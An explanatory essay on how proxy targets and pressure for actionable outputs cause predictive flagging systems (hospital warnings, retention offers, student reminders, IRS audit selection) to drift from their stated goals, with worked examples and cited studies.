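# How pressure for actionable outputs reshapes what predictive AI systems learn to flag

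## What a flagging system learns, and how it can leave its goal

A flagging system is software that picks out cases for someone to act on. Tax authorities use them to choose which returns to audit, hospitals to choose which patients a doctor should examine, banks to decide which loans to refuse, and social media companies to choose which posts to show a user. Most use machine learning. Developers give a model many past cases and the outcome of each, and the model learns patterns that link the two and uses them to estimate the outcomes of new cases.

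Organisations that run flagging systems want predictions their staff can act on. This preference is sensible, because a warning nobody can act on wastes money, but the pressure it creates may change which cases the system flags. Objective drift is a gap between what the organisation says a system is for, which is its stated goal, and what the system in effect selects for. The gap may exist from the first day or grow over time.

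### A hospital warning, step by step

Suppose a hospital's stated goal is to find patients on its general wards who are becoming dangerously ill, early enough for treatment to help. Its records have no field for "becoming dangerously ill", so the developers choose an event that is recorded, transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours. This is the target, the recorded quantity that they train the model to predict. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

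Each past patient has a label, which is the value of the target taken from the records: 1 if the patient went to intensive care within a day, 0 if not. The model takes in data such as age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and training adjusts it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It then produces a score for each new patient. A score of 0.15 is an estimate that 15 in 100 such patients will go to intensive care within a day.

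The hospital next picks a threshold, say 0.10. The system then flags, or puts forward for action, every patient who scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the coming transfers but also sends nurses on more wasted trips. Some systems instead flag the top of a ranking, such as the twenty highest scores each morning, because a team can visit only twenty patients.

A nurse then goes to the bedside and either follows the flag (acceptance) or rejects it (an override). Either way, the visit produces new data. Suppose the nurse calls a doctor, who starts antibiotics, and the patient recovers on the ward without going to intensive care. Her label is 0, so the flag counts as a false alarm. If the hospital later retrains the model on these records, the recovery that the flag helped bring about will count as evidence that patients like her are safe.

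### Accurate on the target, wrong about the goal

Suppose that 60 of the hospital's last 1,000 patients became dangerously ill. Forty of them went to intensive care. The other 20 did not, because the unit was full or nobody noticed in time. Ten more patients who were not in danger went there for a night's observation after an operation. The records therefore contain 50 labels of 1. A model that reproduced every label would flag those 50 patients and score perfectly when tested against the records. But it would miss 20 of the 60 patients the hospital wanted to find, and a fifth of its flags would be for people who did not need them.

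Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write the outcome that decision-makers care about as Y\* and the recorded proxy as Y. Accuracy is measured against Y, and more training on Y cannot establish how well Y tracks Y\*. They add that in most real deployments the decision affects both quantities, as the antibiotics did above. Some outcomes are also recorded only when someone makes a particular decision, a problem called selective labels. For example, a lender finds out whether a borrower repays only after granting the loan.

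Testing on fresh cases does not expose the gap, because the test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) points out that when both sets of labels are wrong in the same way, developers cannot tell when the model errs. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) came to a similar view in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* after auditing algorithms for hospitals, insurers and technology companies. Routine checks can show that a model performs badly for some group of patients, but not that it has the wrong target, because that requires a person to write down the ideal target and compare the scores with it.

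In one of their everyday examples, a clinic wants to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its model predicts any missed appointment, including those of patients who could not get there. In another, an insurer wants to predict the onset of a disease, but its model predicts the appearance of a billing code. In their experience, models predict the wrong target far more often than they predict the right one badly, though this is based on the organisations they happened to work with and not on a sample of all algorithms in use.

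A model can also meet its target in a way nobody intended. *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) describes a Google model that seemed very successful at finding disease in chest X-rays. When the team looked at which parts of the images it relied on, they found that it was detecting the pen marks radiologists had used to show the problems. This is label leakage, in which a model uses data that exist only because someone already suspected the answer.

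### Rewarding A, predicting A

The worry that a measure can displace the goal it stands for is much older than machine learning. Managers know it from *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of Kerr's 1975 essay. In one of its cases, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because underpaid customers were more likely to complain than overpaid ones.

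Kerr traces such failures to four causes. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they overrate the parts of a job that are easy to see. Sometimes they are hypocrites and the reward produces what they privately want, and sometimes they put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. The first two causes apply most directly to flagging systems, but hypocrisy matters too, since an organisation's stated goal may not be its real one.

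Another of Kerr's cases resembles a flagging system in which people do the model's job. In Broward County, Florida, courts appointed experts to judge whether elderly or disabled people were competent. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The higher fee may have biased the experts toward finding incapacity, as Kerr implies, but the figures alone do not establish this. People reach such a hearing only when someone already doubts their competence, and Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee.

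Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations, such as police departments, often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that a reward scheme that looks inconsistent can be a reasonable way to do so. A mismatch between what an organisation measures and what it hopes for is therefore not by itself proof of a mistake.

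Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapted Kerr's title to prediction. They argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Kerr's clerks could guess what the company hoped for but responded to what it counted, whereas a model has only the labels, so any gap between the labels and the goal can carry into its predictions even when no one games the measure.

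The general point is known as Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded in 1997 as: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart had formulated the idea in 1975. Before then, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, central banks had based policy on monetary measures that had a stable relation to inflation, and in most cases the relation broke down.

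How much damage the law predicts depends on the size and spread of the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the discrepancy between proxy and goal as a random quantity. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, only a very weak form of the law holds. If extreme discrepancies are more frequent, a strong form can appear, in which optimising the proxy harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. The benign result still held where extremes of both are rare, and they constructed a case of harmful over-optimisation where extreme discrepancies are common. This matters for flagging because a threshold selects the highest scores, where cases with a badly inflated proxy collect.

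### Where pressure to act comes in

To explain the effect of pressure to act, we need to distinguish two properties of a case. A case is useful to act on when the benefit to the stated goal outweighs the downsides of acting. It is convenient to act on when action is quick, familiar, easily confirmed or takes few resources, whether or not it advances the goal. Often the same case is both. On the ward, a patient with a textbook infection is convenient to act on because the nurses have a routine for it. A vaguely confused patient who needs a scan and a specialist before anyone knows what is wrong is inconvenient to act on, but may benefit most from an early warning.

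Pressure to act can affect a system in four ways. Developers may choose a target because staff can easily respond to it or confirm it. The labels may come from past action, so the model learns where people intervened and misses needs they overlooked. An organisation may tune the system to how users respond, for example by dropping the kinds of flag they tend to override. It may also retrain the model on the results of earlier flags, so that the actions people took on those flags shape later predictions.

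Whether any of this has happened in a particular system comes down to three questions:

- Does the target differ from the goal?
- Does the difference favour cases that are convenient to act on?
- Did pressure to act cause the difference, or did data availability, law or plain error?

The question of cause is the hardest to settle. The hospital in the example might have chosen intensive-care transfers because its staff had a set procedure for them, or because the transfer record was the only one with a reliable timestamp. Either reason would produce the same model. Telling them apart requires evidence of how people made the choice, such as minutes, interviews or direct observation, or a case in which the pressure for actionable outputs changed while the available data stayed the same.

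Passi and Barocas, among the few researchers to observe this work directly, spent six months with a corporate data science team. They found that the people involved negotiate what a model should predict, and that the available data shape the question as much as the goal does. They also describe a hypothetical employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure that, and so settles for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor. Even in this simple case, convenience and data availability are hard to separate. In discussing an algorithm that predicted health-care costs instead of health needs, Mullainathan similarly distinguishes the immediate cause of the failure, which is the label, from the deeper question of why anyone chose it.

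The test also depends on an honest statement of the goal. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The hospital planned to send case managers, who help to arrange discharge, to patients with short predicted stays, with the explicit aim of moving patients through faster. The model learned that people from poorer postcodes tend to stay longer, so the plan would have directed help away from them. The model was never used. Its flags plainly favoured convenient cases, but if throughput was the stated goal, the model had not drifted from it. It would have drifted only if the hospital's stated goal for case management was to help the patients who need it most.

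### Recurring faults in eight deployed systems

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) provide the broadest survey of such gaps. They study systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They drew 47 candidate systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight that were widespread, well documented and serious in their effects. The eight include COMPAS, which US courts use to assess defendants before trial, the video-interview company HireVue, and the online lender Upstart.

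They looked for seven faults:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The target may not match what the developers want to predict.
- The training data may differ from the people on whom the organisation uses the system.
- Social outcomes may be too hard to predict.
- Accuracy may vary between groups.
- People may have no real way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the score.

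Wang and colleagues report evidence of every fault in all eight systems. The evidence is partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 pairings of system and fault, including all seven for Velogica, a life-insurance model. They attribute this to secretive developers and a shortage of research. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the result doesn't show how common the faults are in less important ones. Their definition also excludes software that sends police to places, because its decisions are not about individuals.

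The survey is most concrete about whether target and goal differ. The project's list of targets shows that a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to find child maltreatment but predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years. Facebook's suicide-risk model predicts whether someone assessed the person to be at high risk, which is a record of an earlier judgement. The survey covers convenience and cause in less detail, with one exception. Wang and colleagues argue that some kinds of action fit a predictive model better than others, and that organisations come to favour those. A risk score is easy to use in deciding whether to lock a defendant up, but much less useful for rehabilitating people or helping them turn up for their hearings.

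## Why useful flags differ from accurate predictions

An accurate prediction helps only if someone can use it, so the faults that Wang and colleagues found don't make every preference for actionable predictions suspect. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) quotes an education researcher who said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." The paper also gives an example from medicine. Doctors can use some tumour mutations to choose a drug that blocks a faulty enzyme, but most inherited markers of future disease don't point to any drug.

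Schools and colleges have had mixed results from predicting who will drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and a study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system for schools, which found little or no effect. The two cases differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but Georgia State did connect its data to a specific service. Staff also have to be willing to act. In one pilot for jobseekers, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme likely to help each client most, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

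A model can rank cases by several quantities, and the most accurate predictions do not necessarily produce the most useful flags, even when staff are willing to act on them.

### Three quantities to rank by

Let Y be 1 if a patient deteriorates and 0 if not. Y(0) is what happens if nobody acts, and Y(1) is what happens if someone does. Only one of these ever occurs for a given patient, so researchers have to estimate the other. X stands for everything the system knows about the patient, and E[… | X] means the average over patients who look the same in the data. A system can then rank by:

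- **Risk without action, E[Y(0) | X]:** how often such patients deteriorate when nobody steps in.
- **Risk under past practice, E[Y | X]:** how often such patients deteriorated in the records, where staff treated some of them and not others.
- **The effect of acting, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]:** how much the action changes the chance of deterioration. Since deterioration is bad, a helpful action gives a negative number, and the benefit is the size of the drop.

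Suppose the hospital from the previous section has three patients with these (invented) figures:

| Patient | Risk if nobody acts | Risk if someone acts | Share of such patients treated in the past | Risk under past practice | Drop from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook infection | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% | 30 points |
| Unexplained confusion | 30% | 10% | 10% | 28% | 20 points |
| Late-stage disease beyond treatment | 80% | 78% | 50% | 79% | 2 points |

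The patients' ranking depends on which quantity is used. The patient with late-stage disease has by far the highest risk, but acting barely changes her chances. The patient with the infection would benefit most from action but has the lowest risk under past practice, because staff usually treated such patients and the treatment usually worked.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues find that models of past practice are the most common kind in use. These models can go wrong when practice changes. If a court starts offering services that reduce rearrests, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk of the defendants who now receive them. The paper borrows the term "zombie predictions" for such outdated predictions.

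An effect also depends on the action taken, not just on the person. US courts use the same pretrial risk scores to decide whom to detain and whom to release under supervision, but detention and supervision have very different effects on a defendant's chance of missing his hearing.

Sometimes prediction alone is enough. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because she already knows what umbrellas do and carrying one does not change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs more than a forecast, because she does not know how well the drug will work for this patient. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* to decide when an organisation needs causal estimates (estimates of what an action changes).

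### What it is worth to know the outcome

Liu, Barocas and colleagues built a small model to measure how much different pieces of information help someone who has to act. Each person has two hidden states, X₁ and X₂, each either good (1) or bad (0). Each state is bad with probability p = 0.25, independently of the other, and the outcome is good only if both states are good. A planner can repair one state per person at a cost c, and a good outcome is worth 1. The action value of a measurement is the average net gain from acting on it as well as possible.

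Suppose there are 1,600 college students. X₁ is bad if a student has money trouble, which financial aid would fix, and X₂ is bad if she is behind in maths, which tutoring would fix. On average, 900 students have neither problem, 300 have only money trouble, 300 are only behind in maths, and 100 have both problems. The 700 students with at least one problem will drop out unless the college helps. Help costs 0.3 per student.

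Suppose first that the college knows exactly who will drop out but not why. Its best plan is to give all 700 students the same help, say tutoring. This keeps the 300 whose only problem is maths enrolled and costs 210, for a net gain of 90.

If the college instead knows only who has money trouble, it can give aid to those 400 students. That keeps 300 of them and costs 120, for a net gain of 180. Tutoring the other 1,200 would cost 360 and keep only 300, so the college doesn't tutor them.

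The third option is what Liu, Barocas and colleagues call a pivotal measurement, which identifies the students whose only problem is maths. Tutoring these 300 costs 90 and keeps all of them, for a net gain of 210. With q = 1 − p = 0.75, the general formulas give the same results per student:

| What the college knows | Action value | With p = 0.25 and c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | pq − (1 − q²)c | 0.1875 − 0.4375 × 0.3 ≈ 0.056 |
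| The first state | pq − pc | 0.1875 − 0.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.113 |
| The pivotal measurement | pq(1 − c) | 0.1875 × 0.7 ≈ 0.131 |

(These formulas leave out terms that are zero at this cost.)

All three plans keep 300 students and differ only in how much help the college wastes. The less help a plan wastes, the less accurately its information predicts the outcome. Knowing the outcome predicts it perfectly, while the best prediction from the first state is wrong for 300 of the 1,600 students, and the best prediction from the pivotal measurement is wrong for 400. If help cost more than about 0.43, knowing the outcome would be worth nothing, because helping 700 students would cost more than keeping 300 is worth. The pivotal measurement has some value at any cost below 1.

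Some measurements are pivotal, meaning they indicate which action would help. A doctor who sees the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease knows what to treat, whereas a cough could come from many illnesses. In US colleges, a federal Pell grant comes close to being pivotal because it indicates that a student is short of money and in good academic standing, so financial help is likely to be what the student needs.

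The general theorem covers any yes-or-no outcome that depends on any number of yes-or-no states. Unless a single action would produce a good outcome for everyone, some other measurement has a higher action value than perfect knowledge of the outcome. The proof starts with the best action for someone who knows only the outcome, then constructs a measurement that identifies only the people for whom that action works. The planner can then help the same people without spending resources on the rest.

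The exception is a "sufficient action", one that works for everyone, whatever their hidden states. If the college had such a remedy, no other information would be more useful than knowing who would drop out. Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County may come close, if a large cash benefit that people can spend on their most pressing need helps enough to outweigh the differences between recipients.

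A second theorem extends the result to sets of measurements. A planner can usually improve a set that includes the outcome by replacing the outcome with another measurement. This may fail when the other measurements narrow the group so far that one action works for everyone left. For instance, if no student ever had both problems, a college that knew who would drop out and which of them were behind in maths could infer that the rest needed money.

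These results are about the best imaginable measurement, which a college may not be able to buy. The planner in the model also knows exactly how the states produce the outcome, and every repair works. The theorems therefore prove that accuracy about the outcome is the wrong basis for choosing between a diagnostic test and a risk score, but not that a particular test is better than a particular score.

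### Field experiments on whom to target

Companies that sell subscriptions often send offers to the customers they predict are most likely to leave. Eva Ascarza, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this practice in two field experiments, reported in *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018). A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Because only some customers got an offer, Ascarza could use machine learning to estimate how each kind of customer responded, and then work out what would have happened under different targeting rules.

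Targeting the most responsive customers instead of those most likely to leave reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's award committee. In some cases, targeting the highest-risk customers increased the number who left, perhaps by reminding them that they could cancel.

Risk targeting can still help. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a separate randomised trial in which a telecommunications company put a random subset of the customers likely to leave on a list to be called. This reduced their rate of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The result does not show whether choosing other customers would have helped more.

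*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) makes a similar comparison with student aid. US students must renew their federal aid applications every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and the behavioural science organisation ideas42 ran an experiment with 25,167 community college students who had not yet renewed. A random half received extra texts and emails, and the rest received only the colleges' usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. In a second experiment in 2018, reminders raised it from 38% to 50%.

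Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half of the students. Reminding those with the largest estimated effects would have raised filing from 36.5% to 41.2%, about 68% of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the students least likely to file, who seem to need it most, would have raised it only to about 38.5%. That is less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, and worse than picking students at random.

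The best method used both kinds of information. It estimated each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. The chance of filing is then 1 / (1 + exp(−α(x) − βt)), where α(x) depends on the student, t is 1 if the student gets a reminder and 0 otherwise, and β is the strength of the reminder's effect. This method achieved about 75% of the full gain with half the reminders.

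The formula also explains why the students least likely to file were a poor choice for reminders. If β is 0.5, a reminder raises a 5% chance of filing to about 8%, a 45% chance to about 57%, and a 95% chance to about 97%. The student in the middle is close enough to filing for a reminder to matter. Students who had dropped out before the reminders also responded less than those still enrolled.

### When risk is a good enough guide

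Estimating effects is much harder than estimating risk. An organisation can estimate risk from its ordinary records, but it usually needs an experiment to estimate effects reliably, and a large one if the effects vary only slightly from person to person.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares targeting by risk with targeting by estimated effect, using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. High-risk people seemed to benefit somewhat more in most of the trials, so risk targeting tended to do better than chance, although the difference was within the margin of error every time. Targeting by estimated effect clearly beat risk targeting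 only in the Tennessee trial.

They then simulated very good estimates by letting the effect model see part of each person's actual outcome, which no real system could do. With these estimates, effect targeting clearly won in all five trials. Ranking by effect therefore has a real advantage, but organisations often lack the data to achieve it.

*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022, revised December 2026) explains when ranking people by risk works well. Suppose an action pushes everyone equally hard, as in the reminder formula. If the outcome is rare for everyone, such as buying a product after seeing an advert, the people most likely to buy are also the easiest to sway. If it is common for everyone, such as renewing a subscription, the people least likely to renew are the easiest to sway. In both cases a risk ranking gives the right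 order, as long as the organisation starts from the correct end.

When some people's chances are above 50% and others' are below, starting with those closest to 50% works better. In one simulation, ranking from the highest chance down achieved 25% of the possible improvement over random targeting, while ranking by closeness to 50% achieved 88%. A small experiment with 150 treated people, used only to estimate how strong the action was, raised this to 99%. Estimating effects separately for each of 50 small groups required about 650,000 treated people to do as well.

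Risk is a worse guide for choosing whom to target when people with the same risk respond differently to the intervention. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared the best ranking based on risk alone with estimates of the ad's effect on each user. When the campaign targeted the top 1% of users, the effect estimates did better with data from only a few thousand treated users, and with a million they nearly tripled the campaign's value. They brought no detectable gain when the campaign targeted half of all users, even with data from 8.3 million treated users.

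An organisation may also have moral reasons to help those at highest risk first, even if others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference would have to be for risk targeting to be the better choice. Where effect targeting worked at all, a policymaker usually had to give a fairly high-risk person (at the 75th percentile) at least 4.5 times the weight of a fairly low-risk one (at the 25th). Raji and colleagues argue that organisations should make this choice openly rather than accept the one built into a tool they bought.

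They also point out that if the people in greatest need would gain little, the available action may be too weak for them, and the right response could be a better service rather than a different ranking. This seriously limits ranking by effect, because an organisation that offers only cheap, weak help will always rank the neediest people last.

### Training a model on the decision

Ordinary training rewards a model for predictions close to the recorded outcomes, whether or not an error would change what anyone does. Decision-focused learning trains it on the quality of the decisions that follow. The developers write down a loss ℓ(d, y), which is the cost of making decision d when the outcome turns out to be y. For a model f, let d_f(x) be the decision that would have the lowest expected loss if the model's predictions were true. Training then looks for the model that minimises

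E[ ℓ(d_f(X), Y) ],

which is the average loss when people act on the model's predictions and the real outcomes follow.

Suppose a missed deterioration is 10 times as bad as using up a nurse's visit, and a visit always prevents the harm. The nurse should then visit whenever the risk is above 10%. If a model puts a patient's risk at 80% when it is really 60%, the nurse still visits, as she should. The smaller error of putting the risk at 8% when it is really 12% leaves a patient without a needed visit. Decision-focused training concentrates on errors that change the decision.

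This loss works because the example, like the umbrella one, assumes the action's effect is known. If visits help some patients more than others, the developers also need estimates of the effect. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* builds such estimates into the loss. Its model ranks customers by how much an offer would change their chance of leaving and the money they bring in, minus the cost of the offer. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this model were more profitable than those based on competing models.

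A model trained in this way optimises for whatever costs and benefits the organisation writes into the loss. The retention model maximises the company's profit because its designers chose that objective, and the customer's interests count only if they affect revenue. Suppose that seeing a confused patient takes longer and really costs 1.5, but managers enter 4 because staff dislike these cases. The threshold for such patients rises from 15% to 40%, so a patient with a 30% risk gets no visit, even though the training worked as intended.

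### Benefit minus the true cost of acting

To serve its stated goal, a flagging system should rank cases by how much acting on them would advance that goal, minus the downsides of acting. The benefit depends partly on how likely staff are to follow the flag. The downsides include the staff time and money used, and any harm from unnecessary tests or treatment. When staff time is short, an hour should be valued by the good it could have done for someone else.

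Suppose that preventing one deterioration is worth 10 for each of the three patients in the first table. Seeing the patient with the infection lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, which is a benefit of 3. Subtracting the visit's burden of 1 leaves a net benefit of 2. Seeing the confused patient has a benefit of 2 and a burden of 1.5, for a net benefit of 0.5. For the patient with late-stage disease, the benefit is only 0.2 and the burden is 1, so the visit isn't worth making, although she may need other care. The hospital should flag the first two patients.

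This calculation can reasonably include ease, because easy cases cost less. The US tax agency, for example, has good reason to prefer a cheap audit to an expensive one that would recover the same amount. Drift begins when ease gets more weight than the saving justifies. If the hospital counts every cost at one and a half times its true amount, the net benefit of seeing the confused patient falls from 0.5 to −0.25 and she drops off the list, while the patient with the infection stays on it.

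Drift is worse if the ranking ignores benefit altogether. If patients are ranked only by how short a visit they need, the patient with the infection and the one beyond treatment tie for first place, and the confused patient comes last. A hospital can adopt such a ranking unintentionally, because staff records show the length of a visit the same day, while measuring how much good the visit did may take an experiment with thousands of patients.

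## Targets chosen because they are cheap to record and to follow up

Tax agencies face the same choice as the hospital with its short and long visits, because some audits take an examiner far longer than others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, including some 780,000 that the agency audited. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it does not record race. They trace much of this gap to the choice of target.

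### Auditing a credit for low-paid workers

The study centres on the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and up to $6,143 for one with three or more. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. A claimant can count a child only if the child is related to them in one of several listed ways and lives with them for more than half the year. About a quarter of the money is paid in error, which many observers blame on the complicated rules.

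About one taxpayer in five claimed the credit in 2014, but claimants received just over half of the audits. The IRS conducted 94% of these audits by post. It writes to ask for proof, and if the claimant doesn't reply in time, it usually disallows the claim. In about two-thirds of cases, it audits before paying the refund. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited claimants. It checks returns against a set of rules and official records of births and child custody, scores the suspicious ones, and selects from the highest-scoring returns without human review.

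Fair enforcement under IRS policy includes choosing returns by the likelihood of errors "across all areas of potential noncompliance", according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Dependent Database is meant only to find people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to. But these claimants may also hide business income or invent deductions, in which case the overclaimed credit is only part of the lost tax.

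### Random audits as a check

Ordinary audits cannot show how much the narrower target misses, because they reveal errors only on returns the agency had already selected (the selective-labels problem) and often examine only the suspicious item. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers every year and checks those returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 and used the credit claimants among them to estimate what different targets would have found. Even random audits miss some hidden income, though mostly among the very rich.

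To study race, they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black, bᵢ, from first name, surname and neighbourhood. If Yᵢ is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the audit rate for Black taxpayers is

Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ,

so someone with an 80% probability counts as four-fifths of a Black taxpayer. This method tends to understate the gap. A second method, which fits a straight line to audit rates against bᵢ, tends to overstate it, so the truth should lie between the two. The team checked this against about 2.5 million voter records from North Carolina, where voters had stated their race. The audit rates below come from the lower estimate, which puts the IRS's actual rate at 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants.

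Black claimants might simply have underreported more tax. To test this, the team used Bayes' rule:

Pr(audit | race, amount) = Pr(amount | audit, race) × Pr(audit | race) / Pr(amount | race)

Ordinary audits supply the first term on the right, and random audits supply the last. Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but at every level of underreporting, the IRS audited them more often than other claimants.

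### Changing the target

Elzayn and colleagues then trained two models on the random audits, using largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns. One predicted how many dollars each claimant had overclaimed in three refundable credits. The other predicted total underreporting from any source. They simulated auditing the 1.45% of claimants each model ranked highest, which matches the real audit rate. They also ranked claimants by the true amounts to see what would happen with perfect prediction.

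| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Mean underreporting per selected return | Selected returns that underreport business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
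| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |

Ranking returns by predicted credit overclaims nearly reproduced the real racial gap, while ranking them by predicted total underreporting reversed it and found 71% more underreported tax per return.

The choice between the two targets affects which errors a model flags. Wrongly claiming a child costs the government at most the value of the credits, but the tax lost through hidden business income has no such limit. Suppose one claimant gains $5,000 by wrongly claiming two children, while another hides business profits and underpays by $20,000, of which $3,000 is overclaimed credit. A model that predicts overclaimed credit would rank the first claimant higher, although the second owes four times as much.

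The random audits found wrongly claimed dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of non-Black claimants' returns. One likely reason is that fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support. The largest amounts of hidden business income were more common among non-Black claimants.

The target does not explain the whole gap. With perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap would still be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2 points in reality. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when the claimant is Black.

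The IRS keeps its selection formula confidential, so the simulation is indirect evidence of what the agency selects for. But its actual audits also followed predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting.

### Whether the extra tax justifies the extra cost

The returns that the narrower target misses are expensive to audit. An audit cost an average of $369.70 in examiners' time for claimants with gross business receipts above $25,000, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Switching the target from credit overclaims to total underreporting would raise the first group's share of audits from 3% to 93%.

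By these figures, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, but would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. They reached a similar result using much higher cost estimates from the random audits, which take longer because examiners check nearly everything.

That argument works if the IRS can pay for more examiners. On a fixed budget, the more expensive selection would allow only about a tenth as many audits. On the same figures, the cheaper selection yields roughly $180 for each dollar of examiners' time and the more expensive one roughly $30. The comparison is crude, because an agency doing fewer audits would keep only the most promising ones, and a quick postal audit would not find everything that a line-by-line audit does. Still, on the benefit-minus-cost test, a short-staffed agency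 has a good reason to do many cheap audits.

Cost does not fully explain the choice of target. When Elzayn and colleagues subtracted the cost of each audit from its expected yield before ranking the returns, the overall pattern hardly changed. When they kept the share of audits of returns with substantial business income at its actual level, ranking by total underreporting selected more Black claimants than before, but the racial gap was still smaller than the gap in actual audits.

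### Law, politics or convenience

A lack of data is unlikely to explain the IRS's choice, because the random audits recorded total underreporting and the researchers trained a model on them.

Convenience is a more likely reason the IRS audits so many Earned Income Tax Credit claimants by mail. *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, an article republished by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, attributes the large number of these audits to how cheap and easy they are. IRS officials told GAO that audits of claimants are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them, but they also cited the credit's high rate of improper payments.

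Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, and each year the IRS must send the White House budget office a plan with targets for reducing them. Audits of credit claimants have been part of that plan, so the law, rather than convenience, could explain the focus on credits. Elzayn and colleagues disagree. They say the rules effectively require a minimum number of random audits but do not directly restrict the agency from changing the number of ordinary ones. They also say Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other unpaid tax. The agency later cut its audits of claimants by more than half in a single year while the reporting law was still in force, which supports their view.

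Political pressure is harder to rule out. The high audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal, made four years before the IRS introduced the Dependent Database, in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement. The target may therefore reflect what Congress wanted more than what examiners found easy. In that case, cheap postal audits would explain how the IRS could afford to audit so many claimants, but not why it began doing so.

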